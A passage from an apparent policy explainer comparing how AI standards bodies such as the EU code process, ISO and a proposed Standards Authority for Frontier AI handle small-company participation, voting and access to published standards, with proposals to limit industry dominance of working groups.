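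| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Hassabis proposed sparing start-ups; the founders haven't confirmed this | Not announced | Hassabis proposed a majority of independent experts; not confirmed |

None of these bodies has clearly adopted all three replies. The EU comes close, with a threshold and a text that is free to read. Independent experts decided what went into the code, though, so a small company could argue its case but had no vote. ISO offers a formal vote but charges for the published standard.

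Companies also need staff to make use of their votes. Google can send specialists to every working group, while a start-up with 20 employees may not be able to spare one. The steel companies won by bringing more people to a meeting that was open to everyone. Capping the votes of any one industry group and funding places for independent experts would make that tactic harder. These rules would also help a standards body show the balance of interests that American law requires for limited damages.
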